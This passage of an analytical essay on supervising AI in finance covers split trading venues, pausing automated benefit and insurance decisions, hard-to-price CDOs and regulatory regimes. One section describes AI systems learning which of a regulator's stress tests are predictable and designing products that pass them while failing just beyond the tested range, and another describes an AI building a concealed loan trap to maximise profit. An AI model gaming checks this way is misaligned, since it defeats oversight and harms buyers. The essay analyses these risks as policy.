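Brunnermeier proposes splitting markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, regulators could shut it and let essential trading move to the slow one. Markets would be less efficient in normal times, because buyers and sellers spread over two venues find one another less easily. But some people would keep trading skills they might otherwise lose, as drivers with GPS lose the ability to navigate.

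The slow venue would have to handle a substantial share of trading in normal times. If it handled only 5%, it would face up to 20 times its usual volume on the day it was needed. Regulators might have to require some investors to use it regularly, and those investors would reasonably ask who would compensate them for the inconvenience.

It would also be hard to keep AI out, because a person could ask a model what to do and then type in the order by hand. A regulator could instead slow the venue itself, for example by holding one auction an hour, and would then not need to check who had made each decision. An AI could still take part, but it could not start a collapse that ended before anyone noticed. Prices in the two venues would remain connected, however. In 2010 the fall spread from futures to shares within moments because traders dealt in both, and anyone allowed into both venues could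 spread a panic from one to the other. The power to close the boundary may therefore matter more than the separation itself.

### Pausing benefits, insurance and content decisions

When an exchange halts trading, nobody can buy or sell, but the effect of halting a benefits agency's program depends on what the program was doing. Halting cancellations lets people keep their payments, while halting approvals leaves new claimants without money. An agency therefore needs to be able to halt each one separately. The Australian department paused its cancellation powers while job seekers continued to receive income support.

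A threshold like those on an exchange would not have caught the Australian error, because there were too few unlawful cancellations each day to exceed any sensible limit. Thresholds suit sudden failures like Knight's. An agency could stop its program automatically if cancellations rose to three times their usual number, but it would need other methods to detect a fault that had been there from the start.

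Pre-trade limits adapt well to insurance. A regulator could bar a doctor from signing more than 48 refusals in an eight-hour day, which allows ten minutes for each. Under that limit, the batch refusals at Cigna would have required about 150 doctors working full time. The regulator would also have to specify what happens to claims above the limit. If the insurer could leave them waiting, patients who need approval before an operation might be worse off than if they had received a quick refusal they could appeal.

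Delays are more useful here than in markets. A trader has little use for an extra 350 microseconds, but a job seeker with two weeks' notice of a cancellation has time to explain that she was ill. If a fortnight's payment were A$800, two more weeks of support for all 964 people would have cost about A$770,000. But notice helps only those who read the letter and respond, and the agency would also have to give notice to people whose cancellations were lawful.

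An agency could also batch its refusals, holding them until Friday and comparing the totals by region and type of claimant before sending any letters. The comparison might reveal the kind of drift Santoro described. The agency could send approvals immediately, so that only people facing a refusal would wait.

Online platforms have a harder choice, because both action and inaction can do harm within minutes. During a terrorist attack, pausing automatic removals may let a video of the killings spread, while pausing posting silences witnesses and people looking for their families. As a compromise, a platform can slow the spread of messages. In 2020 WhatsApp restricted messages that had already been forwarded many times, so that users could forward them to only one chat at a time, and said that the forwarding of such messages fell by 70%. WhatsApp didn't have to judge what any message said, but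 the limit slowed useful warnings as much as rumours.

An agency can also come to depend on automated decisions as much as a market does. Suppose a program decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and the remaining staff can decide 500. If the agency switches the program off for ten working days, 95,000 claims will be left waiting. To avoid such a backlog, the agency would have to employ more caseworkers than it needs on an ordinary day, and a finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut those extra jobs first.

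## What it takes to understand a financial product designed by AI

People need some idea of what a system is doing to decide sensibly when to stop it. The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that supervisors cannot understand what automated systems devise. Financial products are a good test of this premise because a product can look safe for years and then suddenly fail.

### What AI contributes to product design

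AI already helps design fairly simple investments. In 2019 HSBC launched an index of American shares that software running on IBM's Watson helps choose, and firms have since sold savings products linked to it. In 2025 the American broker Public introduced a tool that turns a typed idea, such as companies that would gain from an ageing population, into an index a customer can buy. J.P. Morgan has used neural networks to decide how to hedge some of its derivatives. A language model can also draft an event contract and write the rules for settling it. Such a contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event happens, such as an interest-rate cut.

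These examples give premise 5 little support. Anyone can look up the shares in an index, no matter how the software chose them, and anyone can read an event contract's rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI has designed a more complicated product from start to finish, because a prospectus describes the product's terms and risks but not how the bank arrived at them.

A more worrying possibility is a product whose terms are entirely public but which experts still cannot value. After the 2008 financial crisis, Brunnermeier and three computer scientists argued in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak et al., 2012) that people could build such products without AI.

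### Derivatives and pools of mortgages

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as a share price or whether other people repay their loans. Neither side has to own the shares or loans. Suppose a contract pays $1 million if the Dow index is above a certain level in a year. If the chance of that is 40%, the contract is worth $400,000 to a buyer who cares only about the average return.

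A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pays investors from a pool of loans in a fixed order. A shorter 2011 article by the same researchers, with the same title, describes a bank with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. If 10% of borrowers default on average, the pool is worth $90 million. The bank sells a "senior tranche", which has a claim to the first $80 million, and keeps the rest. Senior investors lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand if defaults are independent.

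The bank knows its borrowers better than the investors do, which creates what economists call the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose one car in five is worthless and the rest are worth $1,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800, so owners who know their car is good keep it, and soon only the bad cars are for sale.

A CDO reduces this problem. Suppose investors expect 10% of borrowers to default and the bank knows that 15% will. Investors who bought the whole pool would overpay by $5 million. Those who bought the senior tranche would overpay by only about $150,000, because the bank's own share absorbs nearly all the extra losses. The 2011 article gives the chance that the senior tranche still pays in full as roughly 99.9%. The correct figure is about 93%, but the argument still holds because most of the shortfalls would be small.

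In 2007 and 2008 defaults were not independent, and many supposedly safe tranches collapsed. Arora and his co-authors set this problem aside. They assume buyers have the right model of how loans behave and ask whether anything could still go wrong.

### A contract that only its author can price

Some problems are easy to set but very hard to solve. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is easy, but finding the two factors from the product takes much longer. No known method would factor a suitable 1,000-digit number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Arora and colleagues base a derivative on this difficulty. The contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors.

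Suppose a seller multiplies two large primes to make a number that ends in 1, and offers a contract that pays $1 if the unemployment rate, in whole percent, matches the last digit of either prime. The primes must end in 3 and 7, 1 and 1, or 9 and 9. Forecasters see a 40% chance that unemployment will be 3% and almost no chance that it will be 1%, 7% or 9%. The contract is therefore worth about 40 cents if the primes end in 3 and 7, and almost nothing otherwise. The seller knows which primes it chose. The buyer can work out only that randomly chosen primes would end in 3 and 7 about half the time, which suggests a price of 20 cents. But a seller who can get 20 cents has an incentive to choose primes that make the contract nearly worthless.

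A regulator could read this contract, a bet on the factors of a large number, in a minute and explain it accurately to a parliament, but still not know what it was worth. The regulator could also ban it with little harm, because nobody needs to make such a bet.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

The paper's more serious claim is that a bank can hide the same kind of secret in ordinary-looking CDOs. The bank now has many loans, sorted into classes such as mortgages in one state to people with similar credit scores. It knows which few classes are bad, while buyers know only roughly how many bad ones there might be. It builds many CDOs, each from a pool of loans that all come from different classes, and publishes the contents of every pool. To keep the mathematics simple, the paper assumes that good loans default half the time, bad loans always default, and each CDO pays a fixed sum unless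 defaults exceed a threshold.

If a pool contains D loans, of which t are bad, the average number of defaults is:

$$t + \frac{D-t}{2} = \frac{D+t}{2}$$

The actual number of defaults varies around this average, with a standard deviation of about √D/2. In a pool of 10,000 good loans, about 5,000 default, give or take 50. Suppose the product fails if more than 5,150 default, which is three standard deviations above the average and happens about once in 700 times. If 100 of the loans are bad, which is the square root of the pool's size, the product fails about 2% of the time. If the bank includes 300 bad loans, only 3% of the pool, the product fails half the time.

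Suppose the bank has 1,000 such pools and 15,000 bad loans. About two products fail if it spreads the loans evenly, 15 to a pool, but about 26 fail if it puts 300 in each of 50 pools. The bank pays investors out of what borrowers repay, so it keeps whatever the failed products do not pay out. Arora and colleagues call the group of corrupted products a "boobytrap".

### Why a buyer might not find the trap

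A table can show which loans went into which products, with a row for each class of loan, a column for each product, and a tick wherever a product contains a loan from that class. If the bank assigned loans to products at random, the ticks are spread fairly evenly. A trap is a set of rows and a set of columns with too many ticks where they cross. A buyer with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possible set of rows, even without knowing which classes were bad. A pattern that dense almost never arises by chance, so finding one would expose the bank.

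Real buyers cannot check every set of classes that might be bad. If 20 classes out of 1,000 are bad, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20. A computer that checked a billion billion sets every second would need about 800,000 times the age of the universe to check them all.

A buyer can catch a clumsy trap with smarter methods, such as counting how many classes each pair of products has in common, because trapped products share more than expected. The bank therefore has to keep its trap sparse enough that no known method can detect it. Computer scientists call the buyer's remaining task the hidden dense subgraph problem. The paper assumes, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

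The damage depends a lot on the type of product. With the all-or-nothing products in the example, a trap can cost buyers more than the bad loans would have if they had bought all the loans directly. In an all-or-nothing CDO built out of other CDOs, a trap can wipe out nearly the whole payment. It does much less damage to an ordinary CDO, which loses value gradually. If each class holds 100 loans, the paper's formulas imply that bad loans cost a buyer with unlimited computing power very roughly a hundredth of what they would cost without a CDO, and a real buyer a tenth. Ordinary CDOs therefore still protect buyers, though much less than economic theory predicted.

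Honest banks lose as well, because buyers who cannot rule out a trap will pay as if there were one. In the paper's example, the products are all-or-nothing and the bank values a dollar of loans at 90 cents in cash. Selling the loans directly loses the bank about 6% of what the portfolio would be worth if every loan were good. Selling CDOs instead cuts the loss to about 2% if buyers have unlimited computing power, but raises it to more than 8% with real buyers.

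### When the losses arrive

In the simplest version of the model, defaults reveal the tampering, because the bad classes are the ones in which every loan has failed. Arora and colleagues therefore describe a harder version, in which good classes have default rates anywhere from 20% to 80% and bad classes from 50% to 80%, so half of the good classes look just like bad ones even after the defaults. Buyers may suspect tampering but cannot find the products that the bank tampered with. This result needs a separate assumption about a slightly different problem, and the 2012 paper does not claim that buyers could never tell that something was wrong.

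In slides for a talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the researchers went further and said that a buyer seemed to have no way to prove in court that the seller had cheated. That underestimates courts, which can consider evidence beyond the contents of the pools. In 2010 the SEC accused Goldman Sachs of misleading investors about a CDO called Abacus by not telling them that a hedge fund betting against the product had helped choose the mortgages. According to the 2011 article, two banks lost almost $1 billion on it. The SEC's case rested largely on emails and marketing documents, and Goldman paid $550 million to settle.

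If an AI had arranged the pools, there might be no such emails. A program that could identify the bad loans, and was instructed only to maximise the bank's profit, could produce a trap without anyone having thought of one. The bank's staff could then truthfully deny any intention to cheat.

### Whether the mathematics of 2026 has made detection easier

AI systems and mathematicians overturned several long-standing beliefs about computation in 2026, so an assumption from 2012 needs checking. Researchers know most about planted clique, a close relative of the dense subgraph problem. An example is finding a hidden group in which everybody knows everybody else, among a million people who otherwise know each other with a probability of one half. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) notes that finding a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as planted clique in some settings.

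In that crowd, the largest such group that arises by chance has about 40 members, so an exhaustive search could in principle find a hidden group of 50. The best fast algorithms used to need a hidden group of about 610. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lower this to about 330, with a running time that grows a little faster than the square of the number of people. They also report that, as of September 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for hidden groups that grow more slowly than the square root of the crowd. Progress of this kind would force a dishonest bank to hide a somewhat smaller group.

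The theoretical evidence for hardness is less solid than it was. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) derives minimum running times for recovering planted dense subgraphs, but only by relying on a rule of thumb, which is very roughly that if methods based on counting small patterns fail, other fast methods will fail too. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a new paper called "The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false", so at least one general form of the rule has apparently failed. But a counterexample to the rule does not give a buyer a way to find a trap.

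In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Even if the proof is right, it has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the proof's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold.

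The argument about the factoring contract may be weaker than the one about the CDOs. Parekh's *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that America's National Security Agency has urged an immediate move to stronger encryption, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Parekh also quotes a joint statement by government agencies that recent AI advances pose no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

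*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes gossip about unpublished discoveries and discusses the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Rumours are no reason to drop the assumption, but a practical method for solving all such problems would also find dense subgraphs. A company that kept such a method secret could value products that its customers and regulators could not.

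### Designs that resist tampering

The trap works because each product counts defaults, and controlling a few loans is enough to shift the total. The researchers propose a rule that is harder to manipulate. It sorts the loans into groups of three and counts a group as defaulted if most of its loans default. It then combines those results in threes, and so on, covering 6,561 loans after eight rounds. To shift the result much, a bank would have to control around 256 loans, compared with about 81 under a simple count, and larger traps are easier to find. The slides describe the idea as "very preliminary", and pension funds seem unlikely to ask for it.

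A footnote in the 2012 paper mentions a simpler remedy, assigning loans to pools with random numbers from a trusted public authority. Kroll and colleagues suggested much the same for visa lotteries. An official could check that the bank had followed the draw without searching for a trap. But banks often have to balance their pools, for example by region, and every such adjustment gives them back some choice.

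Officials could also demand the bank's own estimates of which classes were bad. They would then only have to count the bad loans in each pool, which a spreadsheet can do. The problem is hard only for someone who lacks the bank's information, and a legislature can decide who gets to see it.

### Brunnermeier's test of understanding

In the 2026 paper discussed earlier, Brunnermeier offers a more general account of what it means to understand something. People understand a phenomenon, for the purpose of a particular question, if learning more about its inner workings would not change their answer. In symbols:

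$$\lVert a(M,i) - a(M',i) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here M is a person's picture of the phenomenon and M′ is any correct but more detailed picture. The letter i stands for any change of circumstances the question covers, a is the answer derived from each picture, and ε is the largest difference that would not matter.

Brunnermeier uses aspirin as an example. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned from experience what it did. Scientists worked out the mechanism only in 1971, and the discovery did not change how doctors prescribed it. By this definition, society had understood aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. No single person has to understand every part either, provided that people have good reason to trust those who understand the other parts.

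Understanding is asymmetric when one side understands how the other will respond, but the other side's best understanding of the first keeps misleading it. Brunnermeier illustrates this with the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but that helped it win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once experts understood the move's purpose. Aspirin never created this asymmetry, because a drug does not adapt to what people expect of it.

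The definition is useful because it ties understanding to a question. A supervisor might understand a product well enough to say what it pays in a normal year but not what happens if a large bank fails. The drawback, as Brunnermeier acknowledges, is that a new discovery can show that people did not understand something, but nothing can show that they do. For example, in the early 1980s researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors had understood aspirin well enough to treat adults' headaches but not feverish children, and for most of a century they had no reason to notice the difference.

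The bank and the buyer describe the trapped CDO in exactly the same terms, so it is not a case of asymmetric understanding. The buyer lacks only some information and an impossible amount of computing time. A supervisor can fail in two separate ways: they may be unable to work out an answer, or they may misunderstand the product altogether. Disclosure solves the problem with the trapped CDO, but it would help much less with a strategy that nobody could explain in human terms.

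### Knowing how a product works and knowing how it behaves

A financial contract with fixed terms does not change its behaviour once it is on sale, even if an AI wrote it. This suggests that a regulator can test how the contract behaves under stress without examining how the AI arrived at it.

The trapped CDO shows what can go wrong with that approach. A test that raised the default rate of every class by the same amount would give the same results for products with and without the trap. Only a test that made the bad classes fail together would reveal it. With 20 bad classes out of 1,000, the tester would have to pick the right set from 3 × 10⁴¹ possibilities. Aspirin's unknown mechanism mattered little partly because millions of people had taken it in all sorts of conditions. A new financial product has no such history, and its worst conditions may occur once in a generation.

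An AI can also design a product around the test a regulator will use. Brunnermeier warns that AI systems can learn which of the authorities' tests are predictable and which variables the authorities' models leave out. Suppose a regulator always tests products against a 30% fall in house prices. A program told to find the most profitable product that passes might produce one that survives a fall of 30% and collapses at 31%. This could happen without anyone intending it, because protection against the larger fall costs money and doesn't help the product pass.

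Regulators can keep some tests secret and vary them at random. They can also look for sudden drops by testing falls of 25%, 26% and so on, but this takes far too many tests when hundreds of variables matter rather than one or two. The regulator then has to know something about how the product works to guess which combinations are dangerous and choose its tests, though it does not need to follow every step of the designer's reasoning.

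Some products keep changing after the sale, such as a fund whose holdings an AI selects each day. Past tests are less informative about these products, and Brunnermeier's comparison with Go fits them better. A regulator can still limit what the AI may buy or how much it may borrow, and then test the worst portfolio those limits allow.

### Hard cases, better examiners and refusal

In 2009, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described the complexity result in a blog post, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*. A reader, Keith Irwin, objected that many problems that are intractable in theory are easy in the cases people meet in practice, and that buyers might need only an approximate price. Barak replied that the assumption concerns typical random arrangements, so it covers the cases the model produces. That is a good answer within the model, but Barak conceded that the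 researchers had not thoroughly studied the derivatives people were trading.

The concession matters because the paper gives no example of a bank that set such a trap, and ordinary mistakes explain a good deal. Rating agencies used simple simulations and did not look for dense subgraphs. The 2011 article cites research in which sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product differed by 17%. In 2006, a supervisor would have learned more by asking what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once than by solving a hard problem in graph theory.

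AI should also make examiners better, and for some products they need the extra computing power. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* considers options on options, in which each layer depends on the value of the one below. Pricing them to an accuracy of one part in a thousand takes on the order of 10¹⁸ calculations for three layers and 10²⁴ for four. The side with the larger computer then has an advantage, and that side could be the regulator. Brunnermeier would require this by banning the sale of any AI-based financial product until the supervisor has a more capable model than the seller's. Governments could keep to that rule only if the companies that build the best models supplied them to governments first. Even with the best model, a supervisor would not know which of a bank's loans were bad unless the bank disclosed it.

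A result from the game of Go is somewhat encouraging. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. It found one that a person could learn to exploit, and in 2023 a strong amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games. The same approach could work for financial products, with one AI searching for conditions in which a product fails and people checking what it finds. Anyone can put those conditions into the product's formula and see what it pays, so an official does not need to know how the AI found the failure.

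If the search finds nothing, the official has weaker evidence, because the AI may have missed something. A computer-checked proof that a product can never lose more than a stated amount would settle that question, even if no official could follow the proof. Sellers could supply such proofs for some designs, but Arora and colleagues doubt there is any simple way to prove that a set of CDOs contains no trap, so a bank required to supply one would probably have to sell something else.

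A regulator can refuse financial products whose sellers cannot show how the products behave. The seller chose the design and knows the most about it, so it is fair for the seller to bear the cost of providing this evidence. The rule should cover only behaviour, because requiring a known mechanism would have kept aspirin off the market for seventy years. Refusing products can also do harm, since some complicated products do spread risk to people who can bear it.

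Premise 5 is therefore too broad. Supervisors can understand most products well enough for the questions they have to answer, and they can refuse many of the others. The premise is more plausible when a product keeps adapting, or when the danger comes from several products together. A regulator that examined a hundred AI-designed products one at a time could understand each of them perfectly and still approve them all, even if they all depended on the same lender staying in business.

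## What financial regulators can do about products they do not understand

A regulator who does not understand a financial product cannot always refuse it. In some systems the seller has to show that a product is sound before selling it, and in others the regulator has to show afterwards that it does harm. The difference matters most for products that nobody fully understands, because the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear.

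### Who has to prove what

| Regime | Who must prove what | When | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The seller must show that the product is useful | Before the first sale | Nobody may sell it |
| Self-certification | The exchange must certify that the contract follows the rules | One business day before listing | Trading begins |
| Product intervention | The regulator must show that the product does harm | Usually after sales have begun | Sales continue |
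| Disclosure alone | The seller must describe the product truthfully | Before the sale | Buyers decide |

A regulator's doubts about a product are enough to keep it off the market only if the product needs approval before it can be sold. The United States required this approval for futures until 2000. It now mostly lets exchanges certify for themselves that new futures comply with the rules, and it relies mostly on disclosure for shares and bonds. The EU and Britain combine disclosure with powers to restrict or ban products.

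### Approval before sale

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) proposes an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before Americans can buy them. The agency would approve a financial product if people were likely to use it more for hedging, which reduces a risk they already face, than for speculation, which adds to their risk. Courts would not enforce contracts for unapproved products. The idea extends a British law of 1774 that stopped people from insuring lives in which they had no financial interest.

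An official could not apply this test just by reading the contract. A farmer who sells wheat before the harvest is hedging, but two people who neither grow nor use wheat can sign an identical contract and be gambling. The agency would therefore have to predict who would buy the product and what other risks they faced. Posner and Weyl illustrate this with contracts that pay according to countries' national income. One estimate put their value as insurance at about $400 per American. But the economist Alp Simsek calculated that if people used them to bet on their own forecasts, the result would be a loss of thousands of dollars per person, because forecasters disagree so much about growth.

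The best argument for approval is that financial harm, like the side effects of some medicines, can take years to appear. Unlike buyers of a bad phone, who soon find out, buyers of a bad financial product may be pleased with it until the next crisis. Approval also moves much of the work to the seller, whose experts would have to supply the evidence, which a bank could not do if it were unable to explain what its AI had designed.

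Critics doubt that the agency would recognise dangerous products. The Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argues that such an agency would not have prevented the 2008 crisis, because few people in 1998 understood the risk building up in subprime mortgages. The economist John Cochrane, in *FDA for Financial Innovation* (2012), accepts that some products need regulating or even banning, but thinks Posner and Weyl overlooked them. This suggests that an agency might overlook them too.

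Approval was also a weak filter in the United States. From 1974 to 2000, exchanges had to show the CFTC that each new futures contract served an economic purpose. According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency never prohibited a contract for failing this test, and it approved futures on inflation, catastrophe insurance and temperature. The test may still have deterred some exchanges from proposing their worst ideas.

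A stricter filter would have stopped useful products too. Posner and Weyl say the agency they propose would probably have rejected share options and interest-rate swaps when they were new. They would not ban options now, because tax rules, capital rules and pricing models now account for them. But people learned to handle options by trading them, so a ban would have prevented that learning as well as the harm. The agency would have approved contracts on regional house prices, which launched in 2006 and attracted only $612 million in positions over a year and a half.

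### Self-certification in the United States

Since 2000, an American exchange has been able to certify to the CFTC that a new contract follows the law and then list it the next business day. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that exchanges listed about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021. In 2025 they certified about 1,600, or more than six every working day.

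People's appetite for betting on sport explains much of the increase, and these figures do not show that AI caused it. But AI could make the next increase much larger. Brunnermeier expects the cost of creating a financial product to fall almost to nothing, while somebody will still have to check each one. That would overwhelm gatekeepers whose offices were set up to review products designed by people.

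The CFTC has only limited ways to stop a contract that an exchange has certified. It can suspend the listing while it investigates a false certification, or sue an exchange for listing a contract that is easy to manipulate. It can also prohibit event contracts that involve crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, but only if it finds them contrary to the public interest. It has used that power twice. A judge overturned the second prohibition in 2024, and the CFTC now considers its reasoning in the first one mistaken.

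The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises the new rules that the CFTC proposed for these prohibitions in June 2026. The proposal listed factors for judging the public interest, such as whether a contract's price would give people useful information. Proskauer's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Event Contracts* explains that the agency could review similar contracts together, which would save time. If the agency issued no order within 90 days, however, the exchange could list the contract or keep it listed, so an overworked agency would approve contracts by default. The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

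Gamblers can trade a useless contract heavily, which weakens the defence of self-certification that such a contract does little damage because nobody trades it. An advisory committee made that argument to the CFTC in 1976, adding that requiring proof of usefulness would hamper innovation. A better defence is that many event contracts are fully collateralised, meaning both sides pay in their largest possible loss at the start. If a contract pays $1 when it rains, one side might put in 40 cents and the other 60. Traders could lose their stakes if the regulator makes a mistake, but no bank would be left with unexpected debts. Trading on event-contract exchanges exceeded $25 billion in 2025, which the CFTC compares with a futures market of around $31 trillion.

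Self-certification is much harder to defend for products that involve borrowing or whose losses have no fixed limit. The exchange earns fees from each contract it lists, and losses from a faulty contract can spread to firms that never traded it.

### Banning a product already on sale

Product intervention allows a regulator to restrict or ban a product after seeing what it does to customers. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, used this power to ban firms from selling binary options to retail customers from 2 July 2018. A typical binary option paid a fixed sum if a currency was above a certain price a few minutes later, and nothing otherwise.

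To ban the products, ESMA had to establish that they raised a significant concern about investor protection, that existing rules did not address it, and that national regulators had not done enough. It also had to review the ban every three months. It renewed the ban until July 2019, by which time most national regulators had adopted their own. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced a permanent ban that April.

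Regulators can use this regime while understanding very little about how a product works. ESMA could base its ban on binary options on their negative expected return and customers' losses, and it would not have mattered whether a person or an AI had designed them. The ban also did not affect other products. But firms had been selling binary options for years before it took effect, and some responded to ESMA's restrictions by steering customers to affiliates outside the EU.

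Loss records are useful evidence only if losses are frequent and begin soon after a product is sold. The collateralized debt obligations of 2006 had mostly paid on time, so a regulator relying on customers' accounts would have found nothing wrong. National regulators in the EU can ban a product as a precaution before anyone sells it, but then they have no losses to cite.

The CFTC notes that people sometimes call event contracts binary options because they pay either a fixed amount or nothing. American exchanges list hundreds of contracts that pay out the same way as those European regulators banned for retail customers. In Europe, though, the firm usually set the price and took the other side of the customer's bet, while on an American exchange customers trade with one another. Both groups of regulators understood these simple contracts well, but they reached very different conclusions about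 whether the public should have them. Better understanding would not have settled that disagreement, which was partly about how much to let people gamble.

### Disclosure alone

Under disclosure alone, a seller can face penalties for lying about a product or leaving out something important, but no official decides whether the product is any good. This approach is cheap and keeps the most useful products on the market. It can protect even buyers who never read a prospectus, because skilled investors who do push the price of a widely traded security towards what it is worth.

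That protection disappears when skilled investors cannot work out the value either. In the scheme that Arora and colleagues described, the bank published the contents of every pool and buyers still could not find the bad loans. Many complicated products also trade too rarely for a sceptic's judgment to affect the price. Posner and Weyl call disclosure rules "notoriously weak" and note that patients have trouble evaluating drugs even with a doctor's help.

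AI may improve disclosure more than it improves the other regimes, since a pension fund's model can read a thousand pages that no trustee would. But the model can only analyse what the seller has to reveal.

### What regulators can see

Regulators need to know where firms use AI before they can decide which products to examine. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20, reported that those authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked common definitions and comparable data. According to Breeden, in 2026 the Board prioritized sound practices for firms that use AI and opened a consultation in June.

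IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms were using AI for trading, research and investment advice, and that some regulators were applying existing rules while others wrote new ones. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund urged authorities to require hedge funds and other non-banks to disclose more about their use of AI, because regulators see less of their activity than of banks'.

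Asking firms to explain their products helps regulators only if the firms understand them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, nearly half of the firms that used AI said they only partly understood it, often because they had bought it from another company.

American regulators have also been losing staff. The CFTC, with a budget of $365 million, had the equivalent of 556 full-time employees at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, down from 708 a year earlier. The SEC, with a budget of about $2.1 billion, had about 4,200 staff in May 2025, down from about 5,000 before the cuts.

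If the CFTC had to approve every event contract and each review took one employee two weeks, the 131 contracts in 2021 would have occupied about six people full-time. The 1,600 contracts in 2025 would have needed about 70, an eighth of the agency's staff. If AI multiplied the filings by ten, the reviews would need about 700 people, more than the CFTC employs. Exchanges could pay for the work, as drug companies help to pay for the FDA's. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, each review would cost about $9,000, which is little for a product that thousands of firms will use but enough to make a small market in rainfall unviable.

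The CFTC is at least about to get better data on event contracts. In November it announced new reporting rules for certain fully collateralised contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that the rules start on 29 January 2027 and require exchanges to collect traders' identities. The agency could then see whether one person was behind several accounts. It still could not apply Posner and Weyl's test, because a record of a bet on rain does not show whether the trader owns a farm.

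### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the British authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would let regulators oversee the services they sell to financial firms. The power had existed for more than a year, and the committee did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use it.

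Breeden replied in April that the Bank had issued principles in 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, including AI models. Its Financial Policy Committee was tracking four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The Bank was also surveying firms, meeting their risk officers, and working out scenarios in which AI harmed the economy or the financial system. Breeden said that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, and that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

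The Bank had not been idle, and a detailed rule written in 2022 would have covered systems that firms have since replaced. The banks and insurers it consulted supported its flexible approach, although firms would be expected to like rules that give them discretion. But nearly everything on Breeden's list was study, guidance or discussion, and the letter contained no new binding limit on how firms use AI. The main survey takes place only every two years, yet Breeden herself warned that the risks could increase rapidly. If the Bank's policy is to wait, it should say in advance what evidence would end the wait, such as autonomous agents carrying out a certain share of trading.

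The most concrete complaint was about critical third parties, and it was mainly a criticism of the Treasury. By April, ministers had not designated any, and officials were still gathering evidence. The Bank can recommend action, but a minister must make the designation, and Parliament can question that minister.

### A better model than the seller's

Brunnermeier believes that AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its risks, but also offers proposals for a bad scenario in which supervisors face systems they cannot understand. One would require supervisors to have a more capable model than the seller's. This rule would apply to the release of AI models as well as to AI-based financial products.

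The meaning of "more capable" is unclear here. A general model may write better code than a hedge fund's trading program and still have less information about the bond market, because the fund trained its program on private data. A supervisor could get the top score on every public benchmark and still fail to supervise that program.

The CFTC's whole budget is far too small to train a leading model, so regulators would have to rent one from the companies that supply the banks. A supplier could then raise the price, withdraw the model, or tell its banking customers more about how the model works than the regulator would like. Brunnermeier warns in the same paper that a few AI companies could become choke points with great political influence, and that a state relying on foreign technology might be unable to enforce its own rules. The stronger-model rule would increase that dependence for most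 countries.

The rule would also be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download, including the near-frontier Chinese ones Brunnermeier mentions. A regulator can tell a licensed bank what to sell, but it can't withdraw a model that is already on the internet. If the rule worked, financial firms could never use the best model available. That would do little harm if the regulator were a month ahead, but a lot if slow government purchasing delayed better fraud detection by two years.

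Regulators who buy their own AI might still not understand these products. Brunnermeier expects traders' AI to keep an advantage over a central bank's AI, because traders' AI can learn from the bank's speeches and past decisions, while nobody publishes the inner workings of the market. A more modest rule would require the seller to give examiners the model it used, the data behind the product, and enough computing time to test both. Nobody would have to rank the models, and the seller would bear the cost.

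### Blunt rules

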